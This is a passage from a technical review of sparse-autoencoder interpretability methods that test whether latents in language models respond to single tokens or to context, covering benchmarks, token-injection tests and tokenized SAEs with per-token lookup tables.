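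Removing neurons gave clearer evidence of a functional difference. When Ait Hou and Hwa removed neurons selective for one meaning by replacing their activations with their averages, GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and fell by 0.10 on the others. Removing neurons selective for the second meaning raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by 0.10 on the others. Removing the same number of sense-blind neurons changed perplexity by less than 0.2 for either meaning.

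They also looked for directions that distinguish a word from its synonyms. In GPT-2, removing 20 such directions reduced the gap between "same word only" and "same meaning only" from 0.119 to 0.047, and removing 50 reversed it. However, their table shows same-word similarity rising and synonym similarity falling, which would widen the gap, so the signs are probably the wrong way round.

### Sense-blind latents in sparse autoencoders

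For SAEs, Ait Hou and Hwa count a latent as active for a word if it fires on more than 30% of the sentences for at least one meaning. An active latent is sense-blind if it fires for both meanings with an index below 0.5. The table shows averages per word for two GPT-2 dictionaries, one with 32,000 latents and one with 128,000:

| Layer | Sense-blind share (32,000) | Sense-blind share (128,000) | Sense-blind latents (32,000) | Sense-blind latents (128,000) | Active latents (32,000) | Active latents (128,000) |
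|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 33.6 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% | 7.4 | 7.6 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% | 4.3 | 4.4 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% | 2.7 | 2.6 | 18.6 | 15.2 |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% | 3.9 | 2.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 |

Ait Hou and Hwa summarise these shares as 18–32% and report 19–36% for Pythia-410M dictionaries with 65,000 latents. The shares are somewhat higher than the average counts would give, probably because they are averages of each word's share. Quadrupling the dictionary size changed the shares by less than five percentage points in every layer.

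These figures cover only latents that are active for the chosen words, and a latent is counted once for each word that activates it, so they don't measure the share of lexical latents in the dictionary. The small samples also cause errors in both directions. A latent with no real difference between meanings has about a 28% chance of missing the cutoff, while one with a true index of 0.8, a large effect by the usual convention, has about a 25% chance of meeting it.

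Dense latents may account for much of the result. Latent 5132, in the smaller dictionary at layer 8, fires on 47.5% of all inputs and is sense-blind for 232 of the 407 words. It therefore contributes 232 / 407 = 0.57 to the average of 2.7 sense-blind latents per word in that layer. If Ait Hou and Hwa applied the same criteria to both figures, this latent accounts for about a fifth of the average, and five like it would account for all of it.

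The 232 words are also weak evidence that the latent encodes word form. With ten sentences per meaning, a latent that fired at random on 47.5% of positions, regardless of the word or its meaning, would count as sense-blind for about 70% of the words, or roughly 285. This is more than the 232 observed.

Latent 5132 might instead respond to a broad class of words. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes "meaningful-word" latents in Gemma 2 2B, which tend to fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Since all 407 test words are nouns or verbs, such a latent could be sense-blind for most of them. But these latents are mainly in early layers, and layer 8 is in the second half of GPT-2. The latent's firing rates on individual words would help settle this. Rates near 100% on nouns and verbs and near 0% on words like "the" would indicate a lexical latent for a word class, while rates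 near 47.5% on every word would mean that the word hardly matters. Recomputing the shares without dense latents would show how much those latents affect them.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) gives more convincing examples of latents that combine meanings. One latent in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary responds to "cookies" both as food and as browser data. Another dictionary has one latent for "too" in both "too hot" and "me too". When the paper adds a training penalty for latents that other latents can easily reconstruct, the resulting dictionaries have separate latents for these meanings. Whether a latent is sense-blind therefore depends on how the SAE was trained as well as on the model.

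Sparse features can also distinguish a word's meanings well when a method selects the right ones. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits the score a model gives a possible next token into contributions from sparse features. Eight features per meaning predicted the meaning of a word in new contexts with 80–92% accuracy in three models, compared with 41–42% after shuffling the training labels. These features describe the predicted token and aren't SAE latents of the current one, so the result shows only that a few features can be enough to distinguish meanings.

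### A benchmark based on the strongest latent

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues test a whole dictionary instead of individual latents in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025). Their benchmark, PS-Eval, has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. In an ideal dictionary, the latent that activates most strongly on the word would be the same in both sentences if the meaning is the same, and different if the meaning changes.

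Minegishi and colleagues add a second sentence that begins "The {target word} means" and read the latent's activation at the target word there, rather than where the word naturally occurs. This keeps the preceding word constant, but the model has to carry the meaning over from the first sentence. It also puts verbs in an unusual position, as in "The save means". The word "means" doesn't affect the activation because it comes after the target word.

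For each of three public dictionaries, the following table shows how often a word's strongest latent was the same in different contexts. The percentages for different meanings are 1 minus the specificity that Minegishi and colleagues report.

| Model | Same latent, same meaning | Same latent, different meaning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 0.66 |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% | 0.51 |
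| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% | 0.52 |

Because the two halves are equally large, a dictionary whose latents did not depend on the meaning would have an accuracy of 0.5. GPT-2 small is clearly above this, but the other two are so close that the difference could be chance. Their strongest latent changes in more than a quarter of the pairs, but almost as often when the meaning stays the same as when it differs, so something else in the context must be causing most of these changes. The Pythia dictionary's name suggests that it was trained on attention outputs, so it may not be comparable with the others.

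Specificity can be low even when the dictionary has latents for the separate meanings, because those latents may be active but weaker than a latent for the word itself or a dense latent that is strong everywhere. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent may not represent the word's meaning. In one of their examples, the strongest latent for "ball" in the sense of a dance promotes "oons", "oon" and "park" as next tokens. They link "park" to social gatherings, but all three tokens are better explained as completions of "ball" ("balloons", "balloon" and "ballpark"), which suggests that the latent responds to the spelling.

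They also trained their own dictionaries on GPT-2 small. At layer 4, accuracy rose from 0.60 with 6,144 latents to 0.67 with 49,152, then levelled off. This seems to conflict with the stable sense-blind shares of Ait Hou and Hwa (see the section on disagreements between scores). Specificity increased from about layer 6 onwards and was higher for attention outputs than for the residual stream. But high specificity can simply mean that the strongest latent is unstable, since a dictionary with randomly chosen latents would have a specificity of nearly 1 and an accuracy of 0.5.

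Their comparison of activation functions relies on the F1 score, which combines recall (how often same-meaning pairs share a latent) and precision (how often pairs that share a latent have the same meaning). Standard ReLU scored highest, with 0.76 at layer 4, ahead of JumpReLU and TopK. However, a dictionary that always had the same strongest latent would score 0.67, as high as the better of the two JumpReLU versions in their table. The TopK dictionary with 384 active latents scored only 0.655, but its recall and precision imply an accuracy of about 0.67, far better than the 0.5 that the single-latent dictionary would get. F1 is therefore a poor basis for ranking these designs. The ReLU dictionary also averaged 531 active latents for a vector of 768 numbers, so it was much less sparse than typical public dictionaries.

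### Other kinds of context dependence

A latent may fire differently on two uses of a word because of the surrounding style or topic rather than the word's meaning. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, compared slang and literal uses of the same words, such as "fire" in a film review and in a report about a burning city. They scored each of the 131,072 latents in a Gemma-2-9B-IT dictionary by its firing rate on slang uses minus its firing rate on literal ones.

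In each of two layers, nine or ten latents were among the top 100 in English, Hebrew and Russian alike. Over 10,000 shuffles of the labels, the overlap averaged 0.74 latents and never exceeded seven. A latent that helps to identify slang in three languages probably represents informal style rather than a particular meaning of "fire", but a test on "fire" alone couldn't distinguish between these possibilities.

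Kialy and colleagues pool all the words in a language before computing the difference, so a latent can score highly by detecting a particular word rather than its meaning. Suppose one word is slang in 90 of its 100 occurrences and another in 10 of 100. A latent that fires on every occurrence of the first word and never on the second fires on 90% of slang uses and 10% of literal ones. Its score is 0.8, although its activation doesn't depend on meaning. Computing the difference for each word and then averaging would give 0. This explanation is less likely for latents shared across languages than for those found in only one.

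A two-meaning test can also miss a dependence on syntax. Ait Hou and Hwa treat "brush" as a noun and "brush" as a verb as separate entries, each with its own pair of meanings. A latent that fires on "brush" only when it's a noun could therefore be sense-blind in the noun entry and inactive in the verb entry, so the test wouldn't reveal its dependence on syntax. Bondielli and colleagues found that simple classifiers could identify most parts of speech well from the SAE latents at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, and concluded that memorising words doesn't fully explain this. The part-of-speech information was spread over groups of latents, so even a latent with only a small difference between noun and verb uses may carry some of it.

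Position causes a similar problem. If both meanings of a word are equally common at the start and end of sentences, a latent that tracks sentence position shows no preference for either meaning, even though it depends on context. The "context-binding" latents in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* may also depend entirely on context without consistently preferring either meaning, because they seem to follow the main idea of a text but represent different ideas in different texts. One pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

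The meanings are partly a matter of convention. *I don't believe in word senses* points out that research on distinguishing word senses largely takes its list of meanings from dictionaries. PS-Eval, for example, treats an open "space" in the jungle and the "space" between someone's teeth as the same meaning. It would count a latent that distinguishes these two uses as an error, even though the latent depends on context. Measuring how much a latent's activation varies within each meaning would reveal this dependence, along with many effects of syntax and position.

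## Removing the context or moving the token into other text

A word rarely appears in every kind of context in natural text. "Discharge" mostly occurs in medical, legal or electrical text, so even a large sample will contain few examples from cookery or sport. Researchers therefore construct the missing cases by running the model on a token with no context, restoring its context one token at a time, or inserting it into unrelated text. They also use texts that imply a word without containing it.

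### Running each token alone

The test measures the unigram activation, meaning the activation that a token produces alone after the beginning-of-sequence marker:

1. For every token in the vocabulary, build an input that contains only the marker and that token.
2. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and take the activation vector at the second position.
3. Encode the vector with the SAE and record the activation of every latent.
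4. For each latent, list the tokens that activate it and compare them with the tokens that activate it in natural text.

For GPT-2's vocabulary, this takes about 100,000 positions, the equivalent of fewer than 800 texts of 128 tokens. It also covers rare tokens that an ordinary text sample would miss.

The marker has to stay because the first token usually has a massive activation. It is also often an attention sink, which *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* describes as a token that attracts a disproportionate share of attention regardless of its meaning. Without the marker, the tested token would come first, and its vector would contain little information about the word. Dooms and Wilhelm keep the marker for this reason and note that models behave strangely without it.

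In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm found that 76% of the latents in a public dictionary respond to at least one token presented alone. They then used these responses to predict which tokens would activate each latent in longer texts. Among the latents that responded, the prediction matched the top activation for 39% and at least one activation for 66%.

The 76% figure is weak evidence that latents are lexical, because the test tries each latent on about 50,000 tokens. A latent that fired at random on one token in 10,000 would have a 99% chance of responding to at least one of them. The match rates are more informative because they compare the response to a token alone with the response in ordinary text.

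### The estimate of 35 to 45%

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35 to 45% of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens. They don't show the calculation, but their match rates give a similar range, from 30% of all latents (76% × 39%) to 50% (76% × 66%).

They also labelled the first 21 latents in the layer by hand:

| What the latent responds to | Latents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 9 | "told", "example", "With" |
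| Several single tokens | 4 | Numbers; "weeks", "months" and "years" |
| Several single tokens, plus wider context | 1 | Adjectives related to fame |
| Pairs of tokens | 3 | The "s" after a number, as in "20s" |
| Pairs of tokens, plus wider context | 1 | Expressions of cause, such as "due to" |
| Wider context | 2 | One related to separators and time |
| Unclear | 1 | |

The nine single-token latents are 43% of the sample, which fits the estimate, but with only 21 latents the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 63%. Including the four latents for several tokens, which are lexical by the definition used here, raises the share to 62%. The estimate therefore depends on whether it includes word classes.

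Dooms and Wilhelm also estimate that almost 70% of latents reconstruct common bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens). This group must overlap with the single-token group, since the two estimates add up to more than 100%. Such overlap is expected because a latent that fires on every "told" also fires on "he told" and "she told".

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* found only one single-token latent in the same layer. However, its strict rules reject many latents that respond to word fragments or have steady activations, and such latents can pass the token-alone test. Neither result is a general estimate of how many latents are lexical.

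### Larger dictionaries

Dooms and Wilhelm repeated the test on dictionaries of different sizes, counting how many single tokens gave each latent an activation above 5. In small dictionaries, latents rarely represented individual tokens or small groups of them. Medium-sized dictionaries had latents for several tokens, and the largest had many latents for specific tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest that the most common tokens get a latent of their own, while less common tokens with related meanings share one.

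A latent that responds to fewer tokens isn't necessarily more lexical. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for all numerals and a larger one has a latent for each numeral. Each of the larger dictionary's latents responds to fewer tokens, but all of these latents are equally lexical. If the larger dictionary instead splits a latent for one word by context, the new latents are less lexical, and some may not respond to the word alone. The fixed threshold of 5 can also affect the comparison if typical activation strengths change with dictionary size.

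### Responses that natural text would not produce

A two-token input is unusual, and a latent may respond to the lack of context instead of the token. Dooms and Wilhelm warn that a latent that fires mostly at certain positions could respond to too many single tokens, or to none. For example, a latent for the start of a text might fire on thousands of tokens in this test, even though none of them activates it later in a text.

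The SAE was trained on some inputs of this kind, because every training text begins with the marker and one token. Dooms and Wilhelm trained their own dictionaries on texts of 256 tokens, so about one training position in 256 had this form. In 300 million tokens, that is about 1.2 million examples, or an average of 23 per vocabulary item, though common tokens account for most of them.

The match rates suggest the problem is real. For 34% of the latents that responded to a single token, the prediction matched none of the activations in longer texts. These latents make up about a quarter of the dictionary. Some may have responded only because the input was so short, while others may respond to words too rare to appear among the natural examples.

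Comparing a latent's activation on a token alone with its activation on that token in natural text helps to show how much the context contributes. Suppose a latent has an average activation of 12 on "recipe" in natural text. If its activation on "recipe" alone is 11, the context adds little. If it is 2, the latent still responds to the token, but the context accounts for most of its usual activation. A latent with an activation of 9 on the token alone and 0.5 in natural text probably responds to the start of the text.

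The test can also miss latents for words that span several tokens, such as "Pierre". Running the whole word after the marker avoids this.

Another option is to place each token in a short template. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, describe an AI agent that writes explanations of latents and can test the whole vocabulary in templates such as "The" followed by the token. For 100 latents in Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, they compared using natural examples from Neuronpedia as the initial evidence with using the latent's response to every token alone after the marker. Each explanation's score combines how often the latent fires on new texts that fit the explanation and how often it stays off on texts that almost fit.

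| Initial evidence | First explanation | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Natural examples | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Single tokens | 72.7% | 88.5% |

Single tokens gave a worse first explanation, as we would expect if some latents need context. The gap shrank from 9.4 to 2.9 percentage points during refinement, but the agent could change the template and add context at that stage. We therefore can't conclude from the 88.5% that single tokens are enough to explain most latents.

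### Finding the shortest sufficient suffix

We can also measure how much context a latent needs. We take a text that strongly activates the latent and find the token with the highest activation. We run that token alone after the marker, then add the preceding tokens back one at a time until the activation recovers. This gives the shortest suffix (stretch of text ending at that token) that is enough to activate the latent.

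Suppose a latent has an activation of 20 on "bank" in the sentence "She rowed across the river and tied the boat to the bank":

| Text after the marker | Tokens | Activation on "bank" |
|---|---|---|
| bank | 1 | 0 |
| the bank | 2 | 0 |
| to the bank | 3 | 0 |
| boat to the bank | 4 | 11 |
| the boat to the bank | 5 | 12 |
| tied the boat to the bank | 6 | 15 |
| and tied the boat to the bank | 7 | 15 |
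| river and tied the boat to the bank | 8 | 19 |
| The whole sentence | 12 | 20 |

The activation becomes positive at four tokens and reaches 90% of its maximum at eight. A lexical latent for "bank" would reach both levels at one token.

Dooms and Wilhelm use these two criteria and include only latents with a maximum activation above 10 so that dead or very weak ones don't affect the result. Their 90% criterion allows for small fluctuations near the maximum. *Neuron to Graph* applied the same procedure to neurons and stopped at half the original activation, which our "bank" latent would reach at four tokens.

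Dooms and Wilhelm plot the results for layers 5 and 10 of GPT-2 small but don't list percentages. In layer 5, short suffixes were enough to produce a positive activation, while latents in layer 10 more often needed longer ones. They also compared ordinary dictionaries with dictionaries that had a lookup table for the current token. The ordinary dictionaries had more latents that needed only one token, and those with a lookup table generally had more that needed three or more.

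Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give some idea of how often latents need context from more than ten tokens back. They cut each activating text to the active token and the ten tokens on each side, of which only the earlier ten matter here. Many latents no longer fired on their own shortened examples, so Tian and colleagues kept only latents that fired on at least 90% of them. They also required 15 examples in a sample of two million tokens.

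Together, these filters removed an average of 35% of latents from dictionaries with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. In larger Gemma dictionaries, they removed 51% at a width of 65,000 and 79% at one million. These percentages don't measure how many latents need a long context, because the filters also remove rare latents, which are more common in wide dictionaries.

### What suffix length can hide

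Suffix length depends on the example as well as the latent. If our "bank" latent needs the word "river" to activate, the phrase "river bank" gives a length of two, but a text that mentions the river 30 tokens earlier gives a length of over 30. Testing perhaps 20 texts per latent, drawn from its whole activation range, is therefore better than relying on the text that activates it most strongly.

A long suffix also doesn't show that the final word matters, because the latent in our example might respond to anything said about boats. We can check by keeping the context and replacing "bank" with "tree". If the activation stays near 20, the latent is contextual. If it falls to zero, the latent depends on both the word and its context.

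Shortening the text also moves the token closer to the start, so a latent that depends on position may switch off even if the removed words were irrelevant. Replacing the earlier tokens with unrelated text of the same length keeps the position constant. Repetition causes a different problem. Dooms and Wilhelm describe a latent that fires only if the final token occurred earlier in the text. Its suffix length would mostly measure the distance between the two occurrences.

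The activation doesn't always rise steadily as tokens are added. It might be positive with three tokens, zero with four and positive again with ten. Recording only the first positive value would give a length of three and hide that the fourth token switches the latent off. The full series of activations is therefore more useful than the shortest length alone.

### Injecting tokens into unrelated text

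Ma and colleagues tested their candidate reasoning latents by inserting tokens into unrelated text. Their main experiments used SAEs for two Gemma-3 models and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They paired seven combinations of model and layer with two reasoning datasets, giving 14 configurations. In each, they selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between reasoning text and general web text.

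For each latent, they ranked tokens by its mean activation on them in the reasoning text. They then compared 500 unmodified pieces of web text, each up to 64 tokens long, with 500 pieces that contained some of the top-ranked tokens or phrases. There were eight ways to insert them:

- Three tokens at the start, scattered through the text, in place of existing words, or as a list separated by commas.
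- Two bigrams or one trigram (a sequence of three tokens) at random places.
- Tokens together with the words that often precede them, in two versions.

They measured each effect with Cohen's d. The strongest of the eight effects determined the latent's class. Averaging the results over the 14 configurations gives:

| Class | Criterion | Average share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8, p < 0.01 | 44% | 23–66% |
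| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

Every model had candidates that were at least weakly token-driven, but their share varied a lot. It ranged from 45% in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B to 90% in layers 17 and 22 of Gemma-3-4B, both on the mathematics dataset s1K. In additional tests on two Gemma-2 models, the share was 43–56%, and at most 8% of the candidates were in the strongest class. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were 67% and 83%.

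Choosing the best of eight insertions inflates the effects slightly, but chance can't explain the result. With 500 texts in each group, a latent with no real response has less than a 1% chance of reaching a d of 0.2 with any of the eight. A more serious problem is that the design compares texts with inserted tokens only to unmodified texts. Inserting any three tokens makes a text less coherent, and some latents might respond to that. Inserting equally common tokens that don't normally activate the latent would control for this.

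A latent in the strongest class, "fully token-driven", can also depend heavily on context, so the classes don't match the definition of lexical latents used here. Suppose a latent always fires at the same strength and is active in 10% of the unmodified texts. It counts as weakly token-driven if the tokens raise this to 17%, and as fully token-driven if they raise it to 43%. A lexical latent should fire nearly every time its word appears.

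Average activations can hide this too. For layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on s1K, Ma and colleagues report:

| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Web text with inserted tokens | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning text | 558.3 | 144.2 |

They conclude from the means that the inserted tokens raise activations to the level of real reasoning text. But a few latents with very large activations dominate these means. The median activation rises only 36% of the way from its level on web text to its level on reasoning text, so the tokens probably reproduce only part of a typical latent's activation on reasoning text. This configuration also has the largest share of context-dependent latents.

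Ma and colleagues chose candidate latents that distinguish two collections of text. The collections have different vocabularies, so this method favours latents that respond to words characteristic of one collection. The 45–90% figure is therefore evidence about this way of finding reasoning latents, not about SAE latents in general.

### Whether the inserted tokens create a context

Inserting several tokens can also add context. "Wait", "but" and "let" together may suggest somebody working through a problem, even if none of them would alone. The trigrams, and the tokens inserted with their usual preceding words, add even more.

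Ma and colleagues used the highest activation anywhere in the text. If inserting "wait" makes a latent fire ten tokens later, on an ordinary word, the latent counts as token-driven even though it is responding to context. Reading the activation only at the inserted token would avoid this error.

Placing tokens at the start causes a further problem because the unrelated text comes after them and can't affect the latent's activation on them. The only context for the third token is the other two, plus the marker if there is one, so the test is close to running a short sequence alone. This method was the most effective for 69.7% of the latents in the Gemma-3-12B configuration above. Ma and colleagues take the result as a sign that the presence of the tokens is usually enough, but it doesn't show that the latent would fire on the same token in the middle of a news report.

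A stricter version would proceed as follows:

1. Choose unrelated texts and a position in each with at least 20 tokens before it.
2. Insert one of the latent's top tokens there, and read the activation at that position only.
3. Repeat with a control token of similar frequency and part of speech.
4. Insert the same top token into texts where it would occur naturally.
5. Compare how often the latent fires in each case.

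A lexical latent would fire on its token in both kinds of text and stay off for control tokens outside its word class. A word-in-context latent would fire only in the natural setting. We should still expect some failures in the natural setting, because a latent can stay off even when the word and context look right to a person. Tian and colleagues asked a language model to write new texts similar to each latent's activating examples. Of 1,347 latents with high explanation scores, 82 fired on at most half of their new texts. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

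### Context without the word

A latent that fires on a word may also fire when the word is absent. For example, a latent for apples might fire on "apple" and also on a description of the fruit in the story about Newton and gravity. To test this, we write texts that imply a word without containing it and check whether the latent still fires. Of the four example latents, only the topic latent would fire on medical text that contains none of tokens 1 to 5.

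Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, compared the latents that a class word activates with those that examples of the class activate. They trained SAEs on the outputs of individual attention heads, using only inputs that didn't contain the class words. For each animal class, they took the 32 latents that the class word activated most strongly and the 32 that its examples activated most often. The two sets shared 15 latents for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles.

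Many of the same latents therefore respond without the class word, but this doesn't show that they depend on context. The animal examples are species names, so a latent that fires on "trout", "salmon" and "fish" could be lexical, responding to a class of words. The overlap also arises partly because the SAEs weren't trained on the class words and could represent those words only with latents learned from other inputs. It could also include latents that respond to every animal. Comparing the word "fish" with examples of birds would show how many of the 23 shared latents are specific to fish, but Saurez and colleagues don't report this comparison.

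Their classification results partly fill this gap. They assigned each example to the class whose word had the most similar latent activations. The table shows the accuracy for the best attention head in LLaMA3-8B:

| Task | Examples | Classes | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Species names | 6 | 92% | 17% |
| Companies | Descriptions | 4 | 77% | 25% |
| Fruits | Descriptions | 4 | 64% | 25% |
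| Emotions | Sentences | 6 | 38% | 17% |

The latents carry information about the class, so they can't all be common to every example. The descriptions of companies and fruits are better evidence of a response to context than the species names, because they identify something without naming it. Even with these descriptions, the latents might be responding to a single associated word. A latent that fires on "Newton" in any text would help to identify the apple, so the test also needs texts that mention Newton but have nothing to do with fruit. Attention heads collect information from earlier tokens, so these results may not apply to SAEs trained on the residual stream.

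Ma and colleagues used paraphrases to test the same question. For 248 cases of latents classed as context-dependent by injection, they asked a language model to rewrite the reasoning texts that activated the latent, keeping the meaning but changing the wording and sentence structure. The latent failed on a rewrite if its activation stayed below 5% of the highest value on the original texts. The language model also wrote texts that contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the latent. No latent met the criteria for representing reasoning.

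One latent in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B fired on calculations broken into steps. It also fired on instructions for packing china that contained "separately" and "individually", but not on paraphrases of the original calculations. It seems to respond to a style of wording, which is a form of context but not the one its original examples suggested. The paraphrases changed many words, so they don't show which ones the latent depends on. Replacing only "separately" with "one by one" would test whether it depends on that word.

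## Adding a per-token lookup table to the dictionary

The scores described so far apply to a trained dictionary, whereas a lookup table changes the dictionary itself. The table supplies a learned vector for the current token, so the latents no longer have to reproduce whatever stays the same on every occurrence of that token. Dooms and Wilhelm, who call this design a tokenized SAE, had the idea while browsing Neuronpedia, where the vast majority of latents they saw depended on the token rather than the context.

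### The table and the unchanged encoder

With t as the current token, the reconstruction becomes

ĥ = b + f₁(h) d₁ + f₂(h) d₂ + … + T(t)

where T(t) is the table's vector for t. The encoder formula is the same as in an ordinary SAE, so we can compute the latents' activations without the table and need it only to rebuild the vector. During training, each stored activation vector must keep its token label, which training code usually discards.

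The encoder still receives all of h, including its information about the current token, although the latents only have to reconstruct h − T(t). A commenter on Dooms and Wilhelm's forum post suggested subtracting T(t) before the encoder as well, so that the SAE wouldn't have to infer what the table already supplied. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that they had earlier trained SAEs without the token directions in the encoder's input. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge normally fires on each of the three words in the right context, but in those SAEs such latents tended not to fire directly, which made them harder to interpret. Keeping the full input therefore helps with word-in-context latents. It also means a tokenized SAE can still have lexical latents, although they are less useful for reconstruction.

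### Initialisation and learning rate

The table starts from the model's own activations. Let u(t) be the vector that the model produces for token t alone after the opening marker. Dooms and Wilhelm set

T(t) = α · u(t)

encoder matrix = (1 − α) · transposed decoder matrix

Both the table and the SAE initially approximate the input, and the balance parameter α determines how much each contributes. A value of 0.5 worked well in all of Dooms and Wilhelm's experiments. The table could also start from each token's mean activation vector in natural text. They preferred u(t) because they expected it to be less noisy, but they didn't test the alternative rigorously.

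The table also needs a higher learning rate, because training updates each token's vector only when that token occurs. Dooms and Wilhelm reasoned that multiplying the rate by the number of active latents should even out the updates, but found that even higher rates worked better. They used up to 0.01 for the table and 0.0001 for everything else.

The sizes of the dictionary and the vocabulary may explain the hundredfold difference in learning rate. In a GPT-2 dictionary with 12,288 latents and 30 active at a time, an average latent is active at one position in 410. An average vocabulary item occurs at one position in about 50,000. An average latent therefore receives about 120 times as many updates as an average vector in the table.

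### What the best table contains

Suppose the dictionary has no latents, and let c(t) = b + T(t). Training then minimises the squared error

Σ ‖hₙ − c(tₙ)‖²

over all positions n. Each c(t) affects only the positions where token t occurs, so we can solve for one token at a time. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ (hₙ − c(t)) = 0, so c(t) = h̄(t)

where the sum runs over the occurrences of t and h̄(t) is the mean activation vector on t. The remaining error is the sum of ‖hₙ − h̄(tₙ)‖², which is the within-token part of the variance formula with vectors in place of single activations. The best table therefore explains exactly the between-token share of the vector variance.

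We can now add the latents back. For any fixed set of latents, the same argument gives

T(t) = h̄(t) − b − f̄₁(t) d₁ − f̄₂(t) d₂ − …

where f̄ᵢ(t) is the mean activation of latent i on token t. The table holds whatever part of the token's mean vector the latents don't already supply. Substituting this into the reconstruction leaves an error at position n of

(hₙ − h̄(tₙ)) − (f₁(hₙ) − f̄₁(tₙ)) d₁ − (f₂(hₙ) − f̄₂(tₙ)) d₂ − …

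A latent can therefore reduce the error only when its activation differs from its mean for the current token. A lexical latent's activation never differs from this mean, so it takes up one of the active places without improving the reconstruction, and training should favour other latents.

For the four example latents, an ideal table leaves the following shares of variance:

| Latent | Activation the table can replace | Variance left |
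|---|---|---|
| Single word | 1 on token 1 | 0% |
| Word class | 1 on tokens 1–5 | 0% |
| Word in context | 0.5 on token 1 | 53% |
| Topic | 0.5 on every token | 100% |

These percentages are 1 minus the fraction of variance explained by token identity. The topic latent keeps all its variance because the table supplies the same amount on every token, as a constant offset would.

Adding a table can change what a latent responds to. For example, with only the table, the reconstruction along the word-in-context latent's direction on token 1 is 0.5 too low in medical text and 0.5 too high elsewhere. The dictionary can correct this by keeping the latent and storing nothing along its direction in the table. Alternatively, it can store the full value of 1 in the table and learn a latent with the opposite direction that fires on token 1 outside medical text.

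Each solution removes the error with 50 active positions. But if 90 of the 100 occurrences of token 1 were in medical text, the original latent would need 90 active positions and the opposite one only 10. A sparsity penalty would then favour the opposite latent. In a tokenized SAE, a latent for a word in its usual context may therefore become a latent for the same word in unusual contexts.

### Reconstruction and training speed

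On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm compared several SAE designs with and without a table, each with 12,288 latents and trained on about 300 million tokens. With a table, the SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents, for example 30 instead of 40. The table's vector adds one component at every position, so the net saving in this example is 9 components out of 40.

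The table improved reconstruction in TopK SAEs for every layer from 5 to 11. These SAEs had 30 active latents and were trained on about 250 million tokens. The tokenized SAEs reached the ordinary ones' final reconstruction error and prediction loss 6 to 10 times faster, after roughly 25 to 42 million tokens. Adding the table increased training time per token by only 3–5%.

For Pythia-1.4B, they measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations. The table gives the rise relative to the original loss:

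| Layer | TopK | TopK with table | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The table helps at all three depths, but its relative benefit halves between layers 12 and 20. This fits earlier evidence that the token's share of the residual stream shrinks with depth. These SAEs trained on only 70 million tokens, which favours the design that trains faster. Dooms and Wilhelm saw no sign of the ordinary SAEs catching up, but longer training would be a better test.

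### Which latents remain

In the tokenized SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, fewer than 5% of latents responded to any single token presented alone, compared with 76% in the public dictionary for the same layer. These figures may not be directly comparable, because the dictionaries had different training recipes and the 5% figure probably includes only strong activations. Dooms and Wilhelm made a better comparison, using two TopK SAEs that differed only in whether they had the lookup table. They found that the tokenized SAE had far fewer encoder vectors pointing in a similar direction to some token's u(t).

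The remaining latents mostly respond to short sequences, not to topics. Dooms and Wilhelm categorised 26 of the first latents in a tokenized TopK SAE:

| What the latent responds to | Latents |
|---|---|
| Parts of words | 4 |
| Short phrases on one theme, such as "birth" and "death" | 3 |
| Words near punctuation | 3 |
| Pairs of tokens, such as a number before "feet" | 5 |
| Patterns with a gap, such as "in the" plus any token | 2 |
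| Repetition or a sequence of similar items | 2 |
| The theme of the whole text (movie storylines) | 1 |
| Weak activation or unclear | 6 |

Some of these latents could still be lexical. For example, one responds to "particular" and "Specific", and another to "site" and "venue". Others are contextual only in the sense that they depend on the previous token or two. The table removes much of the need for single-token latents, but it has no entries for pairs of tokens, some of which are also frequent in the training text. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to longer sequences, which would require an efficient way to store a very large, mostly empty table.

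They also rated 20 latents from each of five SAEs without knowing which SAE each latent came from. Complexity ranges from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning, and consistency from 1 for no visible pattern to 5 for no exceptions:

| SAE | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
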